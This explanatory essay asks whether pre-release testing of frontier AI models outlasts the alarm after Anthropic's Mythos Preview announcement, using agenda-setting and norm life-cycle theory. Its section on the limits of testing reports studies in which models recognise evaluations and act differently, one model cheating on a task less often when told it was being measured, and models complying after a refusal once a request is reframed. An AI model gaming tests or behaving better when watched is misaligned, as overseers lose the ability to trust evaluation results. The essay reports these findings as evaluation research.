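# Does testing AI models before release outlast the shock that prompted it?

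## What is a capability shock, and what does testing before release involve?

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time, usually test a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. They do much of this testing themselves and invite outside groups and government institutes to do some as well. The practice is only a few years old and is based more on promises than on law. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, made this testing a concern for bank chiefs and federal officials as well as engineers.

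Anthropic announced on 7 April that Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In a few weeks of use, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in an operating system known for its security for 27 years. Anthropic decided not to sell the model to the public and instead gave access to partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

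Anthropic reasoned that the skill used to find and repair software flaws could also be used to find and attack them. It expected similar abilities to spread before long, perhaps to people less committed to using them safely, and wanted defenders to fix their software first. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) suggests that defenders may have needed only a few weeks' head start. That makes software an easier case than biology, where vaccines and stockpiles take far longer to prepare. Project Glasswing was also temporary. In October Anthropic began to move its members into a larger programme, with three tiers of access for security professionals who qualify.

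Companies benefit when their products seem powerful, so outside measurements matter. The most useful came from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. Its simulated attack on a corporate network has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI would not say whether it could break into a well-defended system.

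The research group Epoch AI later pooled about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and estimated that the model was roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a range of three to thirteen months. Those benchmarks mostly measure how well models exploit known flaws. It is less clear whether the model was also much better at finding flaws, since Project Glasswing brought a surge of spending on the search. The model found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited piece of software, and curl's maintainers saw no sign that it outperformed earlier tools.

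### Capability shocks and accidents

A capability shock is a sudden, widely noticed event showing that an AI model can do something dangerous or important that policy had not prepared for. *AI governance challenges part 1*, from the European think tank CFG, counts the sudden emergence of unexpected capabilities among the trickier problems that advanced AI poses for regulators. A jump that only researchers notice in a table of scores is not a shock in this sense. *After Mythos*, a commentary from the policy institute ARI, reports for example that senior federal financial officials held a special meeting with the heads of major American banks within days of the Mythos launch.

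After an accident, such as a plane crash or a plant leak, officials ask what went wrong. The Mythos demonstration frightened people before any large-scale harm had occurred, so Leicht and Phillips-Robins call it a warning shot. Such a warning leaves time to act, which is why *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) ties security and safety policy to demonstrated capabilities, while allowing labour policy to start from measurable effects on jobs.

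A capability shock also leaves room for doubt that an actual disaster does not, because when nothing happens it is hard to tell afterwards whether precautions prevented a disaster or none was coming. Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed its launch. Epoch AI traces part of that argument to comparisons with an early, weaker version of Mythos.

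Real cases can mix capability shocks with accidents. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that by late September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators in response to a series of incidents in which AI systems had acted improperly or in ways their developers did not expect. Those incidents were closer to accidents, so not all the testing of late 2026 can be attributed to the Mythos announcement.

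An earlier shock was OpenAI's release of its chatbot, ChatGPT, in November 2022. It fits the "important" part of the definition better than the "dangerous" part. The release surprised the public and governments, but researchers already knew the underlying technology fairly well. Within a year, the concern that followed had led the British government to found the institute that is now UK AISI, which was in place to measure the next shock.

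### From access to release

In pre-deployment evaluation, the developer or an outside body tests a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before release. Before there is anything to test, developers and subject experts outline how someone might use a model to do grave harm and what currently stops them. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of practice from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes this "threat modelling" as the basis for everything else.

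Testers then need access to the model, and the developer decides who gets it. Its own staff can examine any version, including one without safeguards, which shows what the model could do if a user got round them. Outsiders get only the access the developer offers, which is often limited to sending the model questions and reading its answers, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Anthropic had a first version of Mythos Preview in internal use on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, after a 24-hour check that the model would not damage the company's own systems. It also gave the model to outside groups, including government bodies, who tested areas such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of human control.

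Tests before release measure both a model's abilities and its behaviour. Tests of ability measure what the model can do when somebody deliberately tries to draw the ability out. The Frontier Model Forum describes three common methods. A developer can check whether the new model scores below an older one that it has already judged safe. It can test for the particular skill whose absence, experts think, holds attackers back. Or it can simulate a large part of the threat by giving novices a harmless version of the task and comparing those who have the model's help with those who do not. Tests of behaviour measure what the model tends to do unprompted, such as whether it lies about its work or takes actions that nobody authorised.

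Someone must then judge the results against a threshold. Karnofsky (2024) describes the underlying promise as an "if-then" commitment, meaning that if a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain protections in place and will delay deployment if necessary. Developers publish their thresholds in policies known as frontier safety frameworks. One of Anthropic's thresholds is whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons. At Anthropic, specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment, and a company official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes the final determination. The company therefore judges its own models, and this has become harder. In the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic admits that the model had reached the top of the scale on many of its most concrete tests,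 so the company had to rely on noisy trends and the impressions of its own staff.

If a model crosses a threshold, or comes near it, the developer adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and limits on who may use the model. In June 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had extra safeguards that blocked high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5, which had the relevant safeguards lifted, only to a small number of trusted partners.

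The developer's leadership then decides whether to release, restrict or hold back the model. Mythos Preview is the best-known case of a test result stopping a general release. Test findings clearly drove that decision, but it was discretionary, because the company's safety policy did not require it to withhold the model, according to a footnote in the system card.

Last, the developer publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, safeguards and remaining risks. Anthropic wrote one for Mythos Preview even though the public could not use the model. These reports vary a good deal in quality. Evaluators told NPR that no standard governs what they include or omit, though some outside testers publish their own findings in full.

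### What the tests cannot show

Passing a test shows that a model can do the task, but failing shows much less, because the testers may not have pushed the model hard enough. AISI found that Mythos Preview did better the more computing it was allowed, up to the limit of the test, and expected further gains beyond it. The model also failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part, so AISI drew no firm conclusion about industrial systems. By May a newer version had completed every simulation AISI had, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

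Results from one setting may not carry over to another, either. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, describes a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic argued that single-question tests can miss what happens over a longer conversation, such as when a model refuses a request at first but complies after the user has reframed it several times.

Models increasingly recognise tests, which complicates testing before release. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how well six OpenAI models heeded warnings they met in the middle of a task, both in a safety test and in similar real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The usual fear is the opposite,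 that models behave better when tested. The models' written reasoning identified the situation as a test in 57 to 84% of test cases, against 5 to 24% in real use. Their success seemed to depend on what purpose the reasoning gave for the test. They succeeded 61% of the time when it correctly named heeding warnings, but 23% when it named resisting malicious instructions. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and six models from one company is a small sample.

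There is also some evidence for the usual fear. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum writer peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when told in the instructions that the task measured behaviour. Its predecessor's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Together with the OpenAI result, it suggests that a test score can mislead in either direction, and that nobody can yet predict which.

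Developers have partial remedies. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes using adversarial audits and monitoring during training and use alongside fixed tests. But testing before release does little about a model already in use inside the company that built it, where Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect some of the most serious future risks.

### Practice, norm, commitment, law

People use "norm" loosely for four things that don't always occur together. A practice is what developers do. A norm is a shared expectation about what responsible developers do, whether or not a law requires it, and it shows when others demand an explanation from a company that skips the tests. A voluntary commitment is an explicit promise that the company can withdraw. In September 2026, for example, six technology companies signed a document at the White House that included a pledge to work with an independent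 auditor or evaluator. A law also binds companies that are unwilling to make such a promise.

In 2026, outside testing had some formal backing, but NPR found no law that required it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that both the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI include it. The EU's AI Act also recommends it to large developers. Anthropic's restraint over Mythos had less formal backing and was at most a practice, since one company had done it once. ARI calls the decision responsible but observes that little would reliably compel the next developer to do the same.

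### Four measures of durability

Durability is how far a testing norm persists, and assessing it takes four measures. The easiest to check is whether the law, policy or promise is still in force with the same content. Another is coverage, the share of releases that go through the tests. Coverage depends heavily on definitions, since a developer that tests every "major" model also decides which models are major.

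Depth is how thorough the tests are, judged by how many days testers get, whether any come from outside the company, and whether anyone publishes the results. The biology evaluator SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test GPT-6 Astra, a flagship model of September 2026, but got four. According to a standard several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten, head of policy at Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside testers often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release, and that he expected the time pressure to get worse.

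The remaining measure is effect, or whether a result has ever delayed or changed a release. It is the most informative of the four and the hardest to observe. A developer that finds a problem early and fixes it in training may leave no public trace, and a long run of on-time releases could mean that the models were safe or that the tests were ineffective. The depth of testing helps distinguish the two, since a clean result from four days of testing is weak evidence that a model is safe.

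Suppose that an imaginary developer, Tarnwick, promises after some future shock that outside experts will test every major model before release. Two years later the promise is still on its website, unchanged. Tarnwick has since released twelve models, but it labelled nine of them "updates" and did not send those to any testers. The testers had three weeks with the first of the other three models and two days with the last, and they have published nothing since testing the first. Every model launched on its planned date, including one that the testers warned about the following afternoon. Tarnwick can still truthfully say that it has not dropped its testing rule.

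## Why do sudden events produce new rules, and why does the chance to make them pass?

Promises like Tarnwick's are usually made in the few busy months after a shock, when proposals that had gone nowhere for years suddenly find backers. The best-known explanation comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon. He spent four years interviewing people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), to find out why some subjects got the government's attention and others didn't.

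He built on the "garbage can" model of how organisations make decisions. Its inventors argued in 1972 that problems, solutions, participants and occasions for a decision often exist independently and combine in unpredictable ways, according to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026). A solution may therefore exist before the problem it is used to solve.

### Three streams and a window

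Kingdon divided politics into three streams. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as a problem they should address, perhaps because a death rate jumps, people complain about an existing programme, or a disaster happens. In the policy stream, specialists propose ideas, criticise each other's, and drop those that look unworkable or that offend the people who would have to vote for them. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood, pressure from organised interests and changes of personnel. Each stream moves at its own pace, so a problem can be well known for years while nobody has a workable answer.

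A policy window opens when the three come together. A disaster can open one, and so can a change of government. Somebody still has to connect a proposal to the problem, and Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They have usually spent years on a favourite proposal, and they present it as the answer to whatever problem has just come up. Much depends on how they describe that problem. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis point out that Kingdon's framework is meant for situations in which people can think about the same problem in more than one way. Officials could treat Mythos as a software security problem, which calls for repairs, or as a problem with AI models, which calls for tests.

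By April 2026 the tests were available. Developers had published frameworks, their industry body had written down methods, and UK AISI had been evaluating models for more than two years. Political will in Washington was scarcer. Leicht and Phillips-Robins suggest that many members of the Trump administration took office assuming that the biggest risks would come from regulating AI too quickly. Then major companies with early access to Mythos warned that it could undermine the security of critical infrastructure. Even David Sacks, a former White House AI czar who dismisses most such concerns, conceded that the cyber risks were "more on the real side". In early June, after objections from figures close to Silicon Valley, the White House issued an executive order that set up a voluntary process for sharing models with the government before release. The streams had joined, but the politics stream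 was the weakest, which partly explains why the process was voluntary.

Policy windows close quickly, and Commons Library's *Assessing and opening policy windows* summarises several reasons Kingdon gave. People may believe they have fixed the problem. Even an ineffective law or order relieves the pressure that produced it, so it can close the window. Advocates may fail to get anything done and decide that further effort would be wasted. The crisis may pass, or a key official may leave and the successor may have other priorities. People may also never settle on one proposal.

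The chance to make new rules seems especially likely to be lost after a capability shock because the crisis passes. Flood damage stays visible for months, but after Mythos, engineers repaired flaws that most people had never heard of, and the alarm soon became easy to dismiss.

Acting while the window is open can lead to poor decisions. *The COVID-19 exams fiasco across the UK* uses Kingdon's streams to explain why policymakers, twice in a row, reacted quickly to events outside their control and chose solutions that did not resolve the problem. Washington's reaction to Mythos was similar in some ways. Less than two weeks after the executive order, the administration banned worldwide access to Mythos and barred the public release of OpenAI's latest model. It lifted both restrictions at the end of June.

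Public attention may matter less than this account suggests. Good Authority's *How policymakers ignore the public's priorities* describes a study of 268 scholarly histories of American domestic policy since 1945, which found that significant changes were no more likely when the public considered an issue the country's most important problem. This is compatible with Kingdon's theory, since he never claimed that attention was enough without a proposal and willing politicians. It is harder to reconcile with the simpler idea that public fear is enough to produce a rule. The result is an average over many issues, though, and may hide the few cases in which a sudden event mattered a great deal. It also gives some hope for testing, because if attention contributes little to the adoption of a rule, losing it may do less harm afterwards.

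### How attention fades

Kingdon focused mostly on people in and around government. The economist Anthony Downs had already described the public's side of the same process in *Up and down with ecology* (1972). He argued that Americans rarely keep their attention on any domestic issue for long, even when the problem is serious and unsolved. He called this pattern the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages.

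In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and some experts may be alarmed, but the public has not noticed. In the second stage, alarmed discovery, a dramatic series of events alerts the public, and people become euphorically confident that the country can solve the problem soon. In the third stage, people gradually realise how much a solution would cost, and that part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit many of them. Downs gave the example of cars, which cause congestion and smog but which millions of people keep buying for the mobility. In the fourth stage, interest declines as some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and suppress the thought, and others get bored. By then a newer issue is usually attracting attention. In the last stage, the post-problem stage, the issue gets less attention for a long period, with occasional revivals.

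AI models keep growing more capable whether or not anyone is paying attention, so the danger could well be greater in the last stage than when the public first notices it. That would differ from the pattern Downs described, in which conditions were usually far worse before the public noticed a problem than afterwards.

Downs thought that only some problems go through the cycle, and that these tend to hurt only a minority, to arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and to be unexciting, or to have become so. Dangerous abilities in AI models fit the first two conditions well, because before an accident nobody has suffered, and the same models do useful work for many people and earn their developers money. It is less clear whether they fit the third. Testing is dull, but new models are released with a lot of publicity, and each release might revive interest in what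 a model could do in the wrong hands.

*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) points out that Downs did not make clear whether people realise the costs before or after the government acts. If they realise afterwards, there is already an agency with employees, a budget and people who rely on it, and these don't disappear just because the public has lost interest. If they realise beforehand, their objections can shape the rule. In Washington in 2026, the objections came before the order, and the order relied on volunteers.

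### Is Mythos a focusing event?

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for a crisis or disaster that draws attention to a problem. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland defined it more narrowly as a sudden, relatively rare event that does harm or reveals the possibility of greater future harm. The harm must fall, or threaten to fall, on a particular area or community of interest. Policymakers and the public must also learn of the event at virtually the same time, which makes it hard for insiders to agree on an explanation in private first.

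Mythos was sudden for most people, even if it was only months ahead of the trend. It was also rare, at least at the time. The threatened harm would have fallen on an identifiable community, the banks and software companies whose systems were at risk.

The Mythos announcement hurt nobody, so whether it counts as a focusing event depends on the definition. The encyclopedia article *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* describes focusing events as sudden, rare and harmful, which would exclude the announcement if read strictly. But the article adds that such events can reveal potential future harms, and Birkland's 1997 definition includes events that do only that. The flaws that Mythos found are about as clear a sign of possible harm as a demonstration can give.

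The condition about timing fits least well because, unlike an earthquake, the announcement was planned. Government bodies had tested the model before 7 April, and Anthropic chose the announcement's date, wording and list of partners. A company that schedules its own focusing event can describe the problem before anyone else does, but it also gives doubters a reason to suspect marketing.

On balance, Mythos meets Birkland's definition as a warning of harm to come, but its effect may not last. *Towards understanding the drivers of policy change*, a study of tuberculosis policy in South Africa, draws on Kingdon's view that focusing events have only brief effects unless firmer evidence of a problem accompanies them. For AI, firmer evidence would mean measurements that continue after the headlines stop, such as AISI's repeated runs of the same simulated attacks. An institute founded after one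 shock may therefore produce the figures that keep officials concerned until the next one.

Birkland found that similar shocks could have very different results. After earthquakes, a community of scientists and engineers had proposals ready and a professional reason to press for them. Hurricanes strike the United States far more often, but they had no comparable community, and Congress talked mainly about relief. In nuclear power, two organised camps already opposed each other, and an accident mostly gave them more to argue about. AI resembles both earthquakes and nuclear power, since it has specialists with proposals and an organised opposition that disputes what each event means.

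In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland argued that governments learn from a disaster, rather than merely react to it, when the new policy addresses the failure that the event revealed. After TWA Flight 800 exploded off New York in 1996, Congress tightened airport security against bombs, but investigators later traced the explosion to fuel vapour in one of the aircraft's tanks. Birkland studied aviation security, homeland security, earthquakes and hurricanes, and concluded that real change was more likely when the media covered the event, much of the public cared, advocacy groups were already active and policy ideas already existed. AI testing clearly had the groups and the ideas in 2026, but it's harder to tell how many people outside government, finance and the technology industry cared about Mythos for more than a few weeks.

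### What happens to the rule

None of these writers claims that a rule disappears when attention fades. A closed window makes it hard to pass new rules, but repealing one also requires an open window. Somebody has to convince officials that the rule is a problem, have an alternative ready, and find a favourable political moment. *Planning to fail*, which discusses weakening ambitions in climate policy, applies Kingdon's streams to removing measures that people once considered necessary. Kingdon thought that once a government has established a principle, people get used to it and build it into their routines, and inertia protects it.

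Downs wrote that the institutions and programmes governments create while interest is high "almost always persist", and that they often have some effect even after the public has moved on. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, from the American "War on Poverty" of the 1960s. In 1972 it still existed and many of its programmes were doing well, though it had far less money than it needed to reduce poverty decisively. But the government replaced it with a successor in 1975, and Congress abolished the successor in 1981, though some of its programmes carried on under another department.

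In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explain why such institutions survive. In their theory, punctuated equilibrium, policy stays much the same for long periods and then changes a great deal in a short burst. Politicians create agencies, committees and budgets during a burst of enthusiasm, and these determine who takes part in decisions for decades after the public has lost interest. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* explains that when existing policy is reinforced in this way, anything but modest change faces great obstacles. Fading attention can help a rule, because the people still watching are mostly those whose jobs depend on it.

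This stability preserves the absence of a rule just as well as it preserves a good rule, and it can also preserve a poor first version. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar lesson from the early internet, where initial choices about design and governance had lasting effects.

Peters and Hogwood tested the idea of persistence on the American federal government by coding 2,071 events in which it created, replaced or abolished an organisation between March 1933 and July 1982. Activity came in bursts, and 67% of the events in environmental policy fell between 1970 and 1982. After a burst, the government typically replaced the first organisations with new ones that had similar tasks or served similar people, rather than abolishing them. Peters and Hogwood call this succession. In commerce, successions made up 38% of events in the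 1930s, when the New Deal created many new bodies, and 76% in the 1940s.

Peters and Hogwood also found that activity stayed higher after a peak than it had been before, by an average of 66% across five policy areas. That figure is probably too high, because the last "decade" in the data is twelve and a half years long. By their own counts, transport had about 2.2 events a year before its peak decade and 1.8 after it, although the rate for welfare roughly doubled. They acknowledge that counting organisations has a limit, because an agency can keep its structure while its policies change, or the reverse. Their data also cannot show whether a surviving agency still did its job well.

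On these accounts, a testing rule, or the institute that carries it out, will probably survive the loss of attention, perhaps under another name. The rule is unlikely to get much stronger before the next shock. Funding and senior officials' interest will probably shrink first, so testing should become narrower, shallower and less effective while the rule is still in force.

The forecast is best supported for bodies that have a law, a staff and a budget, the kind Peters and Hogwood studied. It is much weaker for voluntary commitments, which a company can withdraw without waiting for a window. Executive orders are somewhere in between. In October 2023, during the concern that followed ChatGPT, President Biden signed an order that required developers of the most powerful AI models to share their safety test results with the government. His successor rescinded it in January 2025, so one change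 in the politics stream was enough to end it. But the small institute that the Commerce Department had set up to evaluate AI models kept operating. The department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Leicht and Phillips-Robins now call it the government's deepest repository of AI expertise. Peters and Hogwood often found this pattern, in which an organisation changes its name and continues.

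### The case against waiting for a wake-up call

When critics call stricter AI rules politically impossible, many supporters reply that some event will eventually change the politics. Leicht argues in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, an essay written before Mythos, that relying on such an event is risky.

One of his reasons is that near-misses attract little notice. He imagines a test that catches an unreliable model before release, or an AI agent that orders dangerous pathogens from sellers who become suspicious at the last moment. He writes that such cases look good in a presentation, but few make national headlines. Safeguards may make this worse by preventing the small harms that would otherwise serve as warnings. The first harm to get through might then come from a determined group with the resources to do very serious damage.

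Mythos is a strong counterexample to Leicht's point. It had no victims, and the main evidence was a set of test results, yet it led to a presidential order within two months. But it had advantages that most near-misses lack. The developer itself publicised the finding, and large companies that had tried the model took their worries to the government. An outside evaluator who finds something troubling in a little-known model has neither advantage, so Leicht's point may still hold in most cases.

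Leicht also argues that investigators may discover AI's part in a harm too late for it to matter politically. An attack by criminals using AI could look like any other cyberattack, but with more convincing phishing emails or a surprisingly skilled amateur. Officials would tighten network security, and nobody would think about the model until long afterwards. Leicht compares this with COVID-19, where serious discussion of a possible laboratory origin and its implications started years after the pandemic began. He recommends investing in ways to trace harms back to AI. Mythos doesn't test this argument, because Anthropic announced the model's abilities before anybody was known to have used them in an attack.

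Another worry is that the first alarm will lead to the wrong policy. Leicht compares this to the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France completed in the 1930s and that German forces went around in 1940. Luck partly determines which events make the news, and developers work hardest to prevent the worst harms, so the harm that slips through may be minor. If a deepfake caused a stock market panic, for example, politicians would regulate deepfakes rather than the more serious risks.

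In 2026 this was half right. The alarm was about a major risk, since Leicht says cyberattacks are one of the two routes to catastrophe that safety advocates usually mention. The remedy that gained ground was testing before release, which specialists in frontier AI had been proposing for years. But officials did concentrate on the immediate danger. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, called for a system like the one for new drugs, in which developers would have to prove a model safe before release. Leicht and Phillips-Robins object that such reviews suit some risks much better than others. For example, reviewers judge a company's private model partly by its safeguards, but attackers can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. Leicht and Phillips-Robins also worry that officials will act only on what they learn about,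 while anything that developers conceal goes unregulated.

Leicht's last argument is that the first alarm matters most. By the time another comes, politicians have taken positions and passed laws, so the new event changes less. This is probably too strong. ChatGPT had already set off one round of concern in 2023, and Mythos still moved an administration that had come to office wary of regulation. The earlier round had even helped, since UK AISI came out of it. Leicht might answer that Mythos was the first real alarm, because ChatGPT worried people without showing them any particular danger. If so, the voluntary process of June 2026 matters more than its modest terms suggest, because officials facing the next alarm will probably start from it.

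## How does a new practice become a norm that no longer needs attention?

Inertia helps agencies and laws survive, but it does much less to preserve a promise that a company can rewrite whenever it likes. A voluntary practice lasts only if the people who carry it out keep doing so when nobody outside is asking about it. Scholars of international relations have studied how this happens, mostly with practices that spread from a few countries to nearly all, such as women's suffrage. The standard account is Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998).

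The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. A norm differs from a mere practice because other people disapprove when someone breaks it. Finnemore and Sikkink therefore look for norms in how people justify themselves, and treat changes in behaviour as a separate question. When the United States explained why it had to keep using land mines in South Korea, it showed that it recognised the emerging norm against them, because otherwise it would have had nothing to explain. By the same reasoning, a developer that skips outside tests and publishes an excuse provides evidence of a testing norm, even though it has broken that norm.

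### From persuasion to habit

A norm begins with people whom Finnemore and Sikkink call norm entrepreneurs. Henry Dunant, a Geneva banker, was deeply changed by the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. He and his colleagues wanted armies to treat the wounded and medical staff as neutral, and they had to persuade commanders who regarded captured doctors as spoils of war. Norm entrepreneurs usually act from empathy, altruism or belief in the idea, and they work mainly through persuasion, much of which depends on the choice of words. Campaigners against "female circumcision" won little support, partly because many people approve of male circumcision. They gained more once they called the practice "mutilation" and presented it as violence against women.

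The policy entrepreneurs in Kingdon's theory need to succeed only once, while a policy window is open, but norm entrepreneurs have to change what other people regard as normal. To do that, they need an organisation to work from, and that organisation shapes the norm. At the World Bank, for example, many staff economists resisted norms about fighting poverty because they could not quantify many of the costs and benefits.

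In AI, one of the norm entrepreneurs was METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and a company first tried one that September. The Frontier Model Forum, which wrote down the testing methods, belongs to the developers, so it probably recommends little that its members find unworkable.

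The tipping point comes when the entrepreneurs have won over a critical mass of states. As a rule of thumb, this rarely happens before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. After the Seneca Falls women's rights convention of 1848, it took more than eighty years for twenty states, about a third of those that existed in 1930, to give women the vote. About 48 more followed in the next twenty years. Support for a ban on anti-personnel mines grew much faster. Sixty states, again about a third, supported a ban by May 1997, and more than 120 had backed the treaty by the end of the year.

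It also matters which states join. Some are critical, meaning the norm can't achieve its purpose without them. Countries that neither made nor used land mines weren't critical to banning them, but Britain and France, which made them, were. Their decision to support the treaty in mid-1997 may well have contributed to the rush of support that followed. A state can also be critical because of its moral standing, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela. Unanimity isn't necessary, since the United States refused to support the treaty and the norm spread anyway. Finnemore and Sikkink call this account tentative and admit that nobody has explained why norms tip or how to predict when one will.

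A norm cascade is the rapid spread of a norm after its tipping point. Before 1930 no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations, but afterwards countries did so with no domestic pressure. States that have adopted the norm press others to follow, as do international organisations and networks of campaigners, using praise, criticism and sometimes sanctions. The Red Cross, for example, helped states teach their soldiers the new rules of war, and it collected and publicised violations. Governments may give way at this stage even if they find the argument no more convincing than before, because they want other states and their own citizens to see them as legitimate, they want to belong, and their leaders want to think well of themselves.

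In the last stage, internalisation, people stop treating compliance as a choice. An internalised norm is very powerful but hard to see, because nobody argues about it any more. Few people now discuss, for example, whether medical staff should have immunity in war. Norms become internalised largely through professional training, which teaches people what to value as well as how to do things, and through repetition. When Mediterranean countries set out to clean up their sea, ecologists persuaded governments to create new agencies and staff them with like-minded ecologists, who presumably already supported the cleanup.

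Many norms never get that far. Campaigners for temperance included many of the people who worked against slavery and for women's suffrage, but temperance never reached a critical mass. Finnemore and Sikkink collect suggestions about which norms succeed. Norms seem to do better when they are clear, when they resemble something people already accept, and when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm, especially if the chain from cause to victim is short. Testing AI models resembles something people accept, since they already expect the makers of drugs and aircraft to test their products. But the causal chain is long. A skipped test usually injures someone only if a user with bad intentions carries out a plan that could fail at several points, so the victim may never connect the injury to the test.

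### Companies are not states

The life cycle was built around states, which seldom disappear. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and the group changes as newcomers catch up and others merge or fall behind. A third of that group might be three companies, so the norm could fall back below the threshold if one company changed its mind. A government that wants respect also has a reason to join a respectable majority. Companies want respect too, but their investors and customers may reward them for releasing a model first.

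The model has some relevance to companies, though. Finnemore and Sikkink took the term "norm cascade" from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who was writing about social norms within a country, and they mention activists who lobbied McDonald's directly over its sandwich containers. The sequence of persuasion, imitation and habit may therefore carry over to AI developers, even if the one-third figure does not.

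A deeper objection is that the model treats a norm as finished before it spreads. Krook and True (2012), in *Rethinking the life cycles of international norms*, argue that norms are processes that people keep changing after adoption. They followed two norms that the United Nations promoted as complementary in the mid-1990s. One called for more women in decision-making. The other, gender mainstreaming, called for governments to consider how every public policy affects women and men. All 189 member states agreed to both at a conference in Beijing in 1995, and more than 100 countries have since set up government offices for women or introduced quotas for female candidates. But the two norms had come from different parts of the UN system. After Beijing they developed largely separately, often in tension, and people came to present them as alternatives.

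Krook and True attribute both the quick spread of such norms and their disappointing results to vagueness. Each government can interpret a vague norm as it likes, which helps the norm spread but also lets it drift or even reverse later. "Pre-deployment evaluation" is vague in this way, since it covers both three weeks of probing by outside specialists and an afternoon of automated tests by the developer's own staff. If Krook and True are right, rapid agreement on testing would be a reason to examine what each company thought it was agreeing to.

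Disagreement over a norm doesn't always weaken it. Deitelhoff et al. (2013) examine the whaling ban and the "responsibility to protect", the principle that other states should act when a government fails to protect its people from mass atrocities. They distinguish disputes over how a norm applies from disputes over whether it is valid, which are more likely to weaken it. People who argue over whether testers need four days or twenty are disputing how the norm applies, and their argument may even strengthen it, because both sides assume that somebody should test. People who argue that testing before release merely gives foreign rivals an advantage are disputing whether the norm is valid.

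### How norms disappear

The political scientists Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn studied how norms disappear, a stage of the life cycle that earlier research had mostly left out. Their examples in *Why Some Norms Disappear?* (2012) include the norm against using mercenaries and the ban on unrestricted submarine warfare, meaning attacks on merchant ships without warning. They argue that a norm is in danger when somebody breaks it and nobody with the power to respond does so, because others then have less reason to comply. Violations can spread this way, the reverse of the cascade of adoption that Finnemore and Sikkink describe.

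Whether a norm is lost abruptly or gradually depends on how precise it is and how stable its surroundings are. *Norm challenges and norm death* (Panke and Petersohn, 2016) used six case studies to compare norms that governments abolished with norms that they only limited. Governments abolished precise norms when the context changed, but kept vague norms in stable settings and interpreted them more narrowly. This is probably because a reluctant government can reinterpret a vague norm, but has to comply with a precise one, openly break it or abolish it. The paper also found that states challenged norms by breaking them when there was no international negotiating system in which to argue for a change.

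AI testing doesn't fit either case neatly, because most promises to test are vague while the technology and the market change constantly. Still, the finding suggests how different promises might fail. A developer that promises twenty working days of outside testing before every release will probably have to drop the promise publicly when a rival pulls ahead, and people will notice. A company can narrow a promise to test "major" models without announcing it, as Tarnwick did. Precise promises may therefore be easier to lose outright but also easier to defend, since critics can point to the day a company broke one.

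Percy and Sandholtz (2022) reply in *Why norms rarely die* that Panke and Petersohn, along with several other scholars, have pronounced norms dead too soon. They re-examine the norms on mercenaries, submarine warfare, torture and declarations of war, and find that these became obsolete, changed, or gave way to other norms. They think researchers are wrong to measure a norm's strength by compliance. Compliance rises and falls, and a norm that seems to be failing in one decade may reappear in the next because it is part of a larger structure of related norms.

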